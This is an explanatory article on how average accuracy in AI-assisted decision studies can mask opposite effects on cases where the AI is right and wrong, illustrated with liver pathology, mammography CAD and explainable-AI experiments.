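# How average accuracy can hide opposite effects of AI on human decisions

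## How one average combines correct and incorrect AI outputs

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a verdict on a factual claim or a suggested answer, and makes the final decision. To test whether this improves decisions, researchers usually compare the decisions people make with the AI's output (aided decisions) and without it (unaided decisions) on cases whose right answers the researchers know. The same people may make both kinds of decisions, or one group may work without the output while another receives it.

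Studies usually measure how AI help affects decisions by average accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. The net effect of the help is the change it produces in average accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decision, used in 16 of them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI support. Of the 33 that measured performance, 26 used accuracy. Only 13 of the 45 analysed the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong.

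Separating cases by whether the AI's output is right matters because the same help can have opposite effects. A person who follows the AI is right when its output is right (AI-correct cases) and wrong when its output is wrong (AI-incorrect cases). Following the AI when it is wrong is overreliance, and not following it when it is right is underreliance. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. People can reduce overreliance just by following the AI less often, or underreliance by following it more often, but either change increases the other fault. To reduce both at once, they need discrimination, the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

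### The weighted average

Suppose the test set has *N* cases and the AI is right on a share *a* of them. There are then *aN* AI-correct cases and (1 − *a*)*N* AI-incorrect cases. Write *U*₁ for people's unaided accuracy on the AI-correct cases and *U*₂ for their unaided accuracy on the AI-incorrect ones, with *A*₁ and *A*₂ for the aided equivalents. Unaided people get *aN* × *U*₁ + (1 − *a*)*N* × *U*₂ cases right. Dividing by *N* gives their average accuracy:

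unaided average accuracy = *a* × *U*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *U*₂

aided average accuracy = *a* × *A*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *A*₂

Subtracting the upper line from the lower gives the net effect:

**net effect = *a* × (*A*₁ − *U*₁) + (1 − *a*) × (*A*₂ − *U*₂)**

The net effect is the change on AI-correct cases times the AI's accuracy, plus the change on AI-incorrect cases times the AI's error rate. Both changes are in percentage points, so a rise from 60% to 70% is ten points. This is arithmetic, so it holds for any test set as long as each case is in the same group, AI-correct or AI-incorrect, in both conditions. In *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2019) prove the general version for medical treatments. The difference in proportions across a whole population equals the average of the differences within its subgroups, each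 weighted by the subgroup's share of the population.

The two changes are offsetting effects when they have opposite signs. They cancel exactly when the loss on AI-incorrect cases is *a*/(1 − *a*) times the gain on AI-correct ones, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a one-point gain on its correct outputs cancels a four-point loss on its incorrect ones. The ratio is nine to one at 90% accuracy and nineteen to one at 95%. A flat average is therefore least reassuring for a very accurate AI, because people could be doing far worse on its rare errors while small gains on its correct outputs keep the average unchanged.

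### One hundred invented cases

Take 100 invented cases with two possible answers each. The AI is right on 80.

| | AI-correct (80 cases) | AI-incorrect (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right when unaided | 60 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 72 |
| Right when aided | 68 (85%) | 4 (20%) | 72 |
| Change | +10 points | −40 points | 0 |

The formula gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 8 − 8 = 0. A program that everybody ignored would also produce zero, so an evaluator who saw only the two totals could not tell it from one that changes many answers, with a net eight improved and a net eight made worse.

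The split also shows how people used the output. Because only two answers are available, a person who is wrong on a case the AI got wrong has given the same answer as the AI. Aided people therefore agreed with the AI on 85% of its correct outputs and 80% of its incorrect ones, a gap of five points. Unaided people's answers matched 75% of the correct outputs and 40% of the incorrect ones, a gap of 35 points. In this example, people were better at separating the AI's correct outputs from its incorrect ones when they hadn't seen them.

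The simple definition of overreliance can overstate the effect of AI help. Aided people gave the AI's wrong answer on 16 of 20 cases, which counts as 80% overreliance under that definition. But unaided people gave the same wrong answer on eight of the 20, so the help added a net eight errors. Raees and Papangelis note that the common definition counts people as overreliant if they were wrong before seeing a wrong output and stayed wrong, while finer measures include only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

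The AI alone gets 80 cases right, so the aided total of 72 falls well short of complementary performance, which means that the human and AI together are more accurate than either alone. The net effect of zero also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect AI outputs. If the +10 and the −40 stayed the same, the net effect would be +5 points with an AI that is 90% accurate and −5 points with one that is 70% accurate, though people might behave differently with a better or worse AI. Adding extra hard cases to a test set therefore changes *a*, and with it the net effect.

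*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder, real example of this pattern in an experiment on how to present advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. With a single fused recommendation, participants followed the AI on 67.8% of the trials where it was right and overrode it on 43.8% of the trials where it was wrong. When the interface broke the advice into parts and explained it, they followed correct advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%). If every successful override counts as a right decision, the identity gives 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4, or about +5 points (own calculation). This average improvement came from participants following the AI more, and the analysis found no sign that richer interfaces made them better at telling good advice from bad.

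Separating the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong does not always reveal a loss. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of help raised accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 items where the AI was right. On the 76 items where it was wrong, accuracy also rose by 5.3 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance, even though participants adopted the AI's wrong suggestions 61% of the time. Following bad advice lowers accuracy only slightly when the person would probably have been wrong anyway, and on these items even participants who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. Measuring the harm from overreliance therefore requires people's unaided accuracy on the same cases as well as the rate at which they follow wrong advice.

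### Eleven pathologists and eighty liver tumours

*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* (Kiani, Uyumazturk et al., 2020) reports an early medical experiment that separated the effects of correct and incorrect AI outputs. The Stanford team built a program to help pathologists distinguish hepatocellular carcinoma from cholangiocarcinoma, the two most common cancers that start in the liver. The distinction affects treatment because surgeons often treat hepatocellular carcinoma with a liver transplant, which cholangiocarcinoma usually rules out.

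The pathologist selected one or more patches of tumour from a digital slide and uploaded them. The program, a neural network for classifying images, returned a probability for each cancer and a heatmap of the regions behind its prediction. Eleven pathologists, from trainees to liver specialists, each read the same 80 slides twice, at least two weeks apart. They used the program for half of the slides in the first session and for the other half in the second. This crossover design produced 880 unaided and 880 aided diagnoses, so each pathologist's aided diagnoses could be compared with their own unaided ones.

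The pathologists got 790 of the 880 diagnoses right without the assistant (89.8%) and 804 right with it (91.4%). The *p*-value for this gain of 1.6 percentage points was 0.184, which means that if the assistant had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in about 18% of such experiments. A reader who saw only the average accuracy would conclude that the assistant did little.

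Kiani and colleagues then analysed the readings by whether the program had been right, and reported the results as odds ratios. Odds are the number of right decisions divided by the number of wrong ones, so 90 right and 10 wrong gives odds of nine to one. The odds ratio is the odds with the program divided by the odds without it. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 4.289 times as high with the program as without it when the program was right, but only 0.253 times as high, about a quarter, when it was wrong. Chance is unlikely to explain either result, because the 95% confidence intervals (2.360 to 7.794 and 0.126 to 0.507) both exclude 1, the ratio that would mean no difference.

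The analysis of correct predictions used 1,482 observations, and the analysis of incorrect ones used 278. Each reading of a slide contributes one aided and one unaided observation, so there were 741 readings with a correct prediction and 139 with an incorrect one (own calculation). These counts fit the accuracy that Kiani and colleagues report for the program alone, since 741 of 880 is 84.2%. The 14 extra correct diagnoses are therefore the gain on the 741 readings minus the loss on the 139.

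Aided pathologists were right on about 725 of the 741 readings where the program was right and 79 of the 139 where it was wrong, according to counts reconstructed from the accuracies and confidence intervals that the article gives by tumour grade. These counts add up to the reported total of 804. The article does not give the matching unaided counts, but unaided pathologists can have got at most 139 of the AI-incorrect readings right, so the loss on those readings was at most 60 correct diagnoses and the gain on the others at most 74. If, purely for illustration, they got 110 of the 139 right, then aided pathologists made 31 fewer correct diagnoses on those readings and 45 more on the others, a net gain of 14.

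Kiani and colleagues also compared accuracy by difficulty. On the least differentiated tumours, which are the hardest to classify, unaided accuracy was 76%, while aided accuracy was 94.7% when the program was right and only 31% when it was wrong. The 76% covers all slides of these tumours, though, and the ones the program got wrong may well be harder for people too, which probably explains part of the gap between 76% and 31%. The odds ratios are better evidence of harm because they compare aided and unaided readings within the AI-incorrect group.

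The effects also differed between pathologists. Kiani and colleagues ran an extra analysis without two recently qualified pathologists who didn't fit any of the study's experience levels. The remaining nine went from 635 to 655 correct diagnoses, a gain that did reach statistical significance (*p* = 0.045), while the two went from 155 to 149. Two people are too few to say much about pathologists like them, but the overall gain of 14 combines opposite results across pathologists as well as across slides.

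### Why the odds ratios do not average

Putting the two odds ratios into the identity does not reproduce the overall odds ratio of 1.281 that Kiani and colleagues report. Weighting 4.289 by 84.2% and 0.253 by 15.8% gives about 3.65. Averaging the logarithms, a common way to handle ratios, gives about 2.7 (own calculations).

Part of the reason is that the same odds ratio corresponds to a different number of percentage points at each starting accuracy. An odds ratio of 4.289 raises an accuracy of 50% to 81%, a gain of 31 points, but raises 90% to only 97.5%, a gain of 7.5. The liver pathologists were already right on most slides, so even a fourfold rise in the odds could add few correct diagnoses. An odds ratio near one quarter has a larger effect at the same starting accuracy, lowering 90% to about 69%.

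Starting levels are only part of the problem, because the overall odds ratio can differ from the group odds ratios even when those are all identical. Huitfeldt and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in a population that is 25% men and 75% women. Treatment raises the probability of the outcome from 50% to 75% in men and from 25% to 50% in women, so the odds ratio is 3 in each sex. In the whole population, the probability rises from 31.25% to 56.25%, and the odds ratio is 2.83. No weighted average of 3 and 3 equals 2.83. The difference in percentage points does average correctly, since it is 25 in men, in women and in the whole population.

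Statisticians call odds ratios noncollapsible because they can change when a model includes more characteristics that predict the outcome. *Making apples from oranges*, a methods paper on the problem, explains that this happens even in an ideal randomised trial. Kiani and colleagues' models accounted for the slide, the pathologist, the tumour grade and the pathologist's experience. Their odds ratios therefore describe a change for a given pathologist on a given slide, and readers cannot convert them back into raw counts. Attempting this from the reconstructed aided counts gives about 677 and 117 unaided correct diagnoses in the two groups, a total of 794, but the real total was 790. The error is small here but could be larger in other cases. Reporting aided and unaided counts or percentages for each group would make the conversion unnecessary.

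### Fixing the output before the person acts

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any way of dividing the cases. But researchers can read the two changes as effects of the AI's help only if they fix the AI's output on each case before the person can influence it. Otherwise the help can alter which group a case falls into. In *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn political scientists against the general mistake of dividing experimental data by something the treatment could have changed. Doing so can distort the estimated effect even when the researchers assigned the treatment at random.

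The liver experiment does not meet the condition. The program's prediction for a slide was an average over the patches that the pathologist chose to upload, so the same slide could be AI-correct for one pathologist and AI-incorrect for another. It is unclear whether this makes the harm look larger or smaller. A pathologist who misreads a slide on the day of the aided session might upload an unrepresentative patch, which leads the program to the wrong answer too. The reading would then count as a case of harm, although the pathologist might have made the same mistake without the program. Kiani and colleagues also suggest that pathologists may have picked patches carelessly when the diagnosis was obvious to them. That would fill the AI-incorrect group with easy slides on which nobody was likely to be misled, and make the harm look smaller.

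An odds ratio of 0.253 is a large effect, and patch selection is unlikely to explain all of it. Still, the figure is weaker evidence about the effect of wrong outputs than one would expect from a crossover design. The overall comparison of 790 with 804 does not have this problem because it doesn't group results by whether the program was correct. A March 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, nevertheless ranks the experiment among the clearest demonstrations in liver pathology that AI can both help and harm.

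The same difficulty arises wherever an AI responds to what its user does, as conversational systems do. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, tested an AI that formed its suggestion during each consultation. As a partial remedy, the researchers also ran the AI during unaided consultations, hidden from the physician. Its suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 aided consultations and 47 of 120 unaided ones, but these were different conversations. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of aided consultations and 40.4% of unaided ones. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09), and the 40.4% shows that physicians can make the same error as the AI without following it.

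Later work in pathology with one fixed prediction per slide supports the basic finding of 2020, but found fewer cases of possible harm. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists read 115 throat biopsies with and without a program, again in a crossover. Accuracy in recognising invasive carcinoma rose from 90.2% to 92.7% with the program. In 19 of the 312 aided readings of carcinoma slides, the program and the pathologist both missed the cancer. The same pathologist had caught it unaided in only five of those 19 cases. The program may have caused those five misses, but some could reflect ordinary day-to-day variation, since there was only one unaided reading to compare each with.

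In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first on their own and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Their performance improved overall with the AI, but in about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert replaced a correct initial judgement with an inaccurate one from the AI.

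## Mammogram readers with computer-aided detection

Researchers in breast screening found signs of offsetting effects well before the liver experiment of 2020. In screening, a specialist called a reader examines X-ray images of a woman's breasts (mammograms) and decides whether to recall her for further tests. From 1998, readers could use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that searches a digitised mammogram and marks areas that might show cancer. These marks, or prompts, were meant only to direct the reader's attention, and the software did not assess the case as a whole. The reader was supposed to examine the films as usual, then check the prompted areas for anything overlooked and judge whether it looked malignant.

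Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, tested a leading CAD program, the R2 ImageChecker, for the UK's national screening programme. Fifty readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) each read films from 180 women twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order. Sixty of the women had cancer, and screening had caught 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20. The program produced the same output for every reader, so readers could not influence it as the liver pathologists could.

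The prompts made no significant difference. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers recalled, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.80 both with and without them. For specificity, the share of healthy women they did not recall, the interval was 0.81 to 0.86 without prompts and 0.81 to 0.87 with them. Taylor and colleagues ran a second experiment designed to favour CAD, in which all 44 cancers were ones that a film reader had previously missed. Sensitivity rose from 0.78 to 0.81, but the interval for the difference (−0.003 to 0.064) included zero.

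Taylor and colleagues suggested that the program produced too many false prompts, was poor at finding subtle cancers, and could not help readers decide what a suspicious area meant. A simpler explanation would be that readers ignored the program. A team at City University in London studied how people and computers compensate for each other's errors, and it obtained the raw data to look for effects the averages might hide.

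### Decisions aided and decisions hindered

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, compared each reader's two decisions on the same case. A decision is "aided" if the reader was right only with prompts, and "hindered" if the reader was right only without them. The reader could also be right both times or wrong both times. This gives two equations:

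P(right with prompts) = P(aided) + P(right both times)

P(right without prompts) = P(hindered) + P(right both times)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives:

**change in accuracy = P(aided) − P(hindered)**

The weighted average groups cases by whether the AI was right, while this identity groups decisions by how they changed. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), an earlier paper by the team, gives the counts needed to combine the two. The team counted the program as correct on a cancer if it prompted the right place, even if it also prompted others, and as correct on a normal case only if it placed no prompts. We calculated the last column below by subtraction.

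| | Aided | Hindered | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers, program correct | 147 | 113 | +34 |
| Cancers, program incorrect | 73 | 89 | −16 |
| Normal cases, program correct | 103 | 42 | +61 |
| Normal cases, program incorrect | 443 | 495 | −52 |

For cancers, computer-aided detection helped readers in 220 of 2,988 pairs of decisions (7.4%) and hindered them in 202 (6.8%), so sensitivity rose by 0.6 percentage points (own calculation). Readers changed their decision in about 14% of pairs, far more than the net effect suggests. For normal cases, a net gain of 61 correct decisions and a net loss of 52 left nine more correct decisions out of 5,986.

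Readers can change their minds between sessions anyway, so CAD did not necessarily harm every decision classed as hindered. But if the prompts had no effect, readers would be about as likely to change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, whether or not the program was correct. Instead, the balance depended on whether the program was correct, both for cancers (*p* = 0.027) and for normal cases (*p* < 0.001). These *p*-values are probably too small, because the test treats the changed decisions as independent even though many came from the same readers and cases. This matters more for the cancers, where the evidence was already weaker.

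The clearest change was on normal cases without prompts, where false recalls fell from 15.5% to 9.7%. Since the program marked most films, readers seem to have treated an unmarked one as reassuring. Researchers who watched them work saw some use the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. Others used prompts to settle doubtful cases, and one said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Taking reassurance from an unmarked film can spare a healthy woman a needless recall, but it can also lead a reader to dismiss a cancer that the program missed.

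### Splitting by difficulty and skill

The 2013 reanalysis also asked which readers and which cancers the prompts affected. Povyakalo and colleagues defined the difficulty of a cancer, *d*, as the share of readers who missed it without prompts. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero, and the average was 0.24. They measured each reader's discriminating ability, *s*, from the unaided readings:

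*s* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The score measures how well a reader tells cancers from normal cases, which is different from how well they tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones. A reader who recalls everybody has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and so scores 0, while a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

They then fitted two logistic regression models, one to the decisions made without prompts and one to those made with them. Each model estimates the probability that a reader of ability *s* recalls a cancer of difficulty *d*. It does so by predicting the logarithm of the odds of recall from transformed versions of *d* and *s*, their powers up to the cube, and their products. A stepwise procedure began with a constant and kept an extra term only if it improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The estimated impact of CAD is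 the difference between the two models:

impact(*d*, *s*) = *p* with prompts(*d*, *s*) − *p* without prompts(*d*, *s*)

When a reader with an ability of 0.51 assessed a cancer of difficulty 0.28, the estimated probability of recall rose from 66.3% to 75.0% with prompts. When a reader with an ability of 0.758, close to the highest in the trial, assessed a cancer of difficulty 0.5, the estimated probability fell from 73.5% to 51.0% with prompts.

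To check these estimates against the raw data, Povyakalo and colleagues used a plot of the impact to choose dividing lines at *s* = 0.65 and *d* = 0.5. These lines separated 44 less discriminating readers from six highly discriminating ones, and 45 easier cancers from 15 difficult ones. (These are not the same groups as the 45 cancers the program prompted correctly and the 15 it failed on.) With prompts, the 44 readers' sensitivity on the easier cancers rose by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028), while the six readers' sensitivity on the difficult cancers fell by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257).

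Povyakalo and colleagues conclude that the trial found no overall effect because positive and negative effects cancelled out. The group sizes suggest that cancellation is only part of the explanation. The 44 readers and 45 easier cancers account for 66% of all reader-cancer pairs, so a gain of 1.6 points there adds about 1.1 points to overall sensitivity. The six readers and 15 difficult cancers account for 3% of pairs, so their much larger loss subtracts about 0.4 points (own calculations). Without that loss, the overall gain would still have been only about one point, so the average was nearly flat mainly because the prompts helped most readers only a little.

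### How well the split by skill holds up

The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were, and the reported confidence intervals do not account for this. The smaller group has about 90 pairs of decisions, so a fall of 0.145 is about 13 decisions by six people. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they found much the same pattern when they modelled aided and hindered decisions directly. This makes it less likely that the form of the model produced the result, but chance could still explain it because every version uses the same readings.

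Regression to the mean is a further problem. A reader's unaided score reflects both skill and luck, so the six highest scorers out of 50 probably include some who had a lucky session. Their scores would tend to fall on another reading even if the prompts did nothing. Povyakalo and colleagues reply that discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with unaided sensitivity (*p* = 0.08), so selecting readers by ability should not have selected those whose unaided sensitivity was high by luck. This reply is weak because a *p*-value of 0.08 with 50 readers does not show that there is no correlation, and sensitivity is itself part of the ability score.

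Without prompts, the six readers recalled 40.4% of the difficult cancers, compared with 30.6% for all 50 readers. If the six were only lucky and had no real advantage on these cancers, their rate could be expected to fall by about ten points on a second reading (own calculation), which is well within the reported interval. That is an extreme assumption, since some of their advantage was probably real. Selecting cancers for their difficulty would instead tend to hide a loss, because cancers that readers missed unusually often without prompts should look easier the next time.

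The team had dealt with regression to the mean much more directly five years earlier, in *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008). They measured skill and difficulty across sessions with and without prompts, so that a lucky unaided session no longer biased the comparison. They still estimated that prompts harmed the best 10–20% of readers on moderately difficult cancers. But this was another exploratory analysis of the same 50 readers, so it can't serve as a replication.

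This loss occurred on areas that the program had prompted correctly, which makes the cause of the harm less clear. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may have distracted the best readers, or that so many false prompts taught them to be less suspicious of a doubtful area when the program marked it. In the 2013 analysis, the six best readers showed no significant effect when the researchers analyzed correctly and incorrectly prompted cancers separately. Harm to skilled readers is therefore a plausible hypothesis, but the evidence does not show that wrong prompts caused it.

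The 2008 analysis gives firmer support for a simpler split, by whether the program had prompted the cancer. This split does not depend on a dividing line chosen from the results. The researchers used the paper forms on which readers had marked suspicious areas to examine 82 cancerous areas in the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. With CAD, readers were 2.0 points more likely to identify the 48 correctly prompted areas as suspicious, which only just reached significance, and 3.7 points less likely to identify the 34 areas without a correct prompt. The weighted average is −0.4 points (own calculation), which matches the reported overall change.

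The forms also showed that in 13.5% of the recalls of these 45 cancers, the reader had judged the wrong area suspicious. These recalls still count as correct.

*Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes a 2006 study by Taplin and colleagues that found the same split in different readers. In that study, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, they were more sensitive to visible cancers that it marked and less sensitive to those it did not.

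### A test set full of missed cancers

The original trial included few cancers that the program had missed, so the City team built a test set with many more. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes the set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The program had failed on 20 of the cancers, either marking only the wrong places or marking nothing. Twenty readers from the original trial read the cases with prompts and recalled 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cancers were just very hard to detect, the researchers recruited 19 other readers, who examined the cases without prompts and recalled 68% of the cancers.

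Six experienced readers then reviewed the cancers. Based on their answers, the team excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the films. For the remaining 24, sensitivity was 61% with prompts and 73% without. The table gives the results by type of prompt.

| Program's output | Cancers | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt on the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
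| Prompts only elsewhere | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| No prompts | 5 | 33% | 54% |

The differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. But the researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers without CAD also did nine points better on the correctly prompted cancers, though chance could explain that difference, and they recalled slightly more healthy women. They may have been more willing to recall women in general. Subtracting nine points from the other two gaps leaves about three points where the prompts were in the wrong places and 12 where there were none (own calculation). The largest effect still suggests misplaced reassurance, but it is based on only five cancers.

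The readers with CAD had learned in the earlier trial that the program found most cancers, and nobody told them it would now miss two-thirds of them. The experiment shows how such readers may behave when the software fails without warning, but not the net effect of CAD in ordinary screening, where most women are healthy and the program misses a smaller share of cancers.

### Radiologists using current AI

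Recent research suggests that newer software still makes radiologists more likely to miss the cancers it misses. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment by Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026. Radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI, including 14 where the AI missed a cancer and 14 where it raised a false alarm. On the cancers that the AI missed, the radiologists' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they made slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases with AI (0.44 against 0.47), which the researchers interpret as reduced search effort.

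In the Nottingham experiment, median specificity on cases where the AI raised a false alarm was higher with AI (39%) than without it (21%). In the CAD trial, however, false recalls of prompted normal cases rose slightly, from 18.9% to 20.0%. Combining all the cases the AI got wrong in the Nottingham experiment would mix a large loss on misses with a sizeable gain on false alarms, so an evaluation should separate misses from false alarms, as well as correct outputs from incorrect ones.

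*Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, recommends adjusting the AI's threshold to account for the harm from misses. A lower threshold would make the AI flag more cancers, but also more healthy tissue. The CAD trial suggests a possible side effect, because readers who see prompts on most films may find an unmarked one even more reassuring. The Nottingham results come from one vendor's software and radiologists with little experience of using AI, so the size of the loss may differ in routine screening.

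In programmes where two people read each mammogram, the alternative to an AI's opinion is often another person's, which can also mislead. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI with human first readers. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because it flagged too many healthy women at the chosen threshold.

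The evidence on skill is more mixed. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes another July 2026 study, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. This fits the finding that CAD helped less discriminating readers. But an experiment published in 2023 by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that the most experienced readers are the least vulnerable to wrong advice. In the experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers classified 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced readers.

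Both results can be true. Dratsch and colleagues grouped readers by experience, whereas Povyakalo and colleagues grouped them by measured performance, and experienced readers are not necessarily accurate. Dratsch and colleagues also compared readers' accuracy when the suggestions were correct with their accuracy when the suggestions were incorrect. They did not include unaided readings of the same cases, so their figures do not show how much accuracy each group lost because of the advice.

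## Explanations in sentiment and law-test questions

The mammography program marked suspicious areas without giving reasons, so readers had little help judging whether to act on a mark. Explainable AI gives reasons for its output, which should in principle make this easier. It might highlight the words that led it to classify a review as positive, or argue for one answer to an exam question. If people can then reject output when the reasons are poor, explanations improve discrimination.

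*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared an AI that explained its recommendations with one that showed only a confidence level, in a study of 1,626 online workers. This comparison measures the effect of the explanations, not of the AI as a whole. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right, and average accuracy hardly changed.

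### Why the AI should be no better than the people

Earlier studies had found that explanations raised people's accuracy. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight of them and noticed that in every one, the AI alone did better than people working with it. The table shows the four that reported plain accuracy. We calculated the last column.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Blind following that gives the same result |
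| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews (2019) | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% | 65% of cases |
| Fake hotel reviews (2020) | 54.6% | 74.0% | 86.3% | 61% |
| Income category | 65% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Nutrition | 46% | 74% | 75% | 97% |

Blind following here means that people adopt the AI's answer on a random share *f* of the cases and keep their own answer on the rest. Where they adopt it, their accuracy rises from *U*₁ to 100% on AI-correct cases and falls from *U*₂ to zero on AI-incorrect ones. With an AI of accuracy *a*, this gives:

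net effect = *f* × [*a* × (1 − *U*₁) − (1 − *a*) × *U*₂]

Since *a* × *U*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *U*₂ is people's unaided average accuracy, which we can call *h*, the expression simplifies:

**net effect of blind following = *f* × (*a* − *h*)**

Whenever an AI is more accurate than the people using it, following it more often raises their average accuracy, even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In the 2019 hotel experiment, an explanation that did nothing but raise blind following by ten percentage points would have added 3.6 points to average accuracy. A researcher could easily mistake that gain for better judgement. Participants may not have followed the AI blindly, but their average accuracy can't rule it out.

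When the AI and the people are equally accurate, *a* − *h* is zero, and the gains and losses from blind following cancel exactly. Any gain in average accuracy must then come from people choosing better when to follow the AI. Bansal and colleagues therefore set the AI's accuracy close to people's. The drawback is that any explanation that only persuades people to follow the AI is then expected to leave average accuracy unchanged. If the AI were much more accurate than its users, the same explanation would raise the average while still making people worse on cases where the AI is wrong.

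The matching also left more room for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. None of the eight studies had reached it. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

### Three tasks and several kinds of explanation

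In two of the three tasks, participants judged whether reviews were mostly positive or negative, with 50 beer reviews in one task and 50 book reviews in the other. In pilot studies, unaided people got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right. The researchers chose each set of 50 so that the AI got 42 (84%) right. The third task used 20 four-option questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI got 65% of these right, compared with 67% for people in the pilot. In all three tasks, the AI was a further-trained version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

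About 100 people worked under each of these conditions:

- no AI help;
- the AI's recommendation and its confidence;
- the same, plus an explanation of the recommended answer ("Explain-Top-1");
- the same, plus explanations of the AI's two most likely answers ("Explain-Top-2");
- an "Adaptive" version that explained one answer when the AI was confident and two when it was not.

For reviews, the explanations highlighted the words or phrases that had most influenced the AI, as estimated by a method called LIME. In an extra condition, one of the researchers picked the highlighted phrases instead. No automated method gave reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so participants saw short written arguments. The preparation book justified only the correct answers. One of the researchers shortened these justifications and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at similar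 length, so the style gave participants few clues about which answers were correct.

Participants learned after every item whether they had been right. Those judging reviews earned five cents for each correct answer. They could also earn a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy and a larger one for exceeding 95%, but always following the AI would have earned them neither.

### A flat average and an uneven split

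People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time without help and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. With Explain-Top-1, people were right 88% of the time. The general result was the same in the other two tasks.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Relative gain from recommendation and confidence, over no help | 8.5% (own calculation) | 2.2% | 20.1% |
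| Explain-Top-1 against confidence only | *p* = 0.24 | *p* = 0.22 | *p* = 0.64 |
| Adaptive against confidence only | *p* = 0.31 | *p* = 0.28 | *p* = 0.87 |

Every condition with AI help achieved complementary performance, so that benchmark did not separate explanations from a plain confidence score either. Highlights picked by a researcher did no better than LIME's. Participants liked them more, though. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researcher's adaptive highlights found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

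Bansal and colleagues then split the results by whether the AI was right. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, Explain-Top-1 raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy on beer reviews was about one percentage point lower with Explain-Top-1 than with confidence alone. If explanations raised accuracy by one point on the 42 reviews the AI got right, they must have lowered it by about 11.5 points on the eight the AI got wrong (own illustrative calculation from rounded figures).

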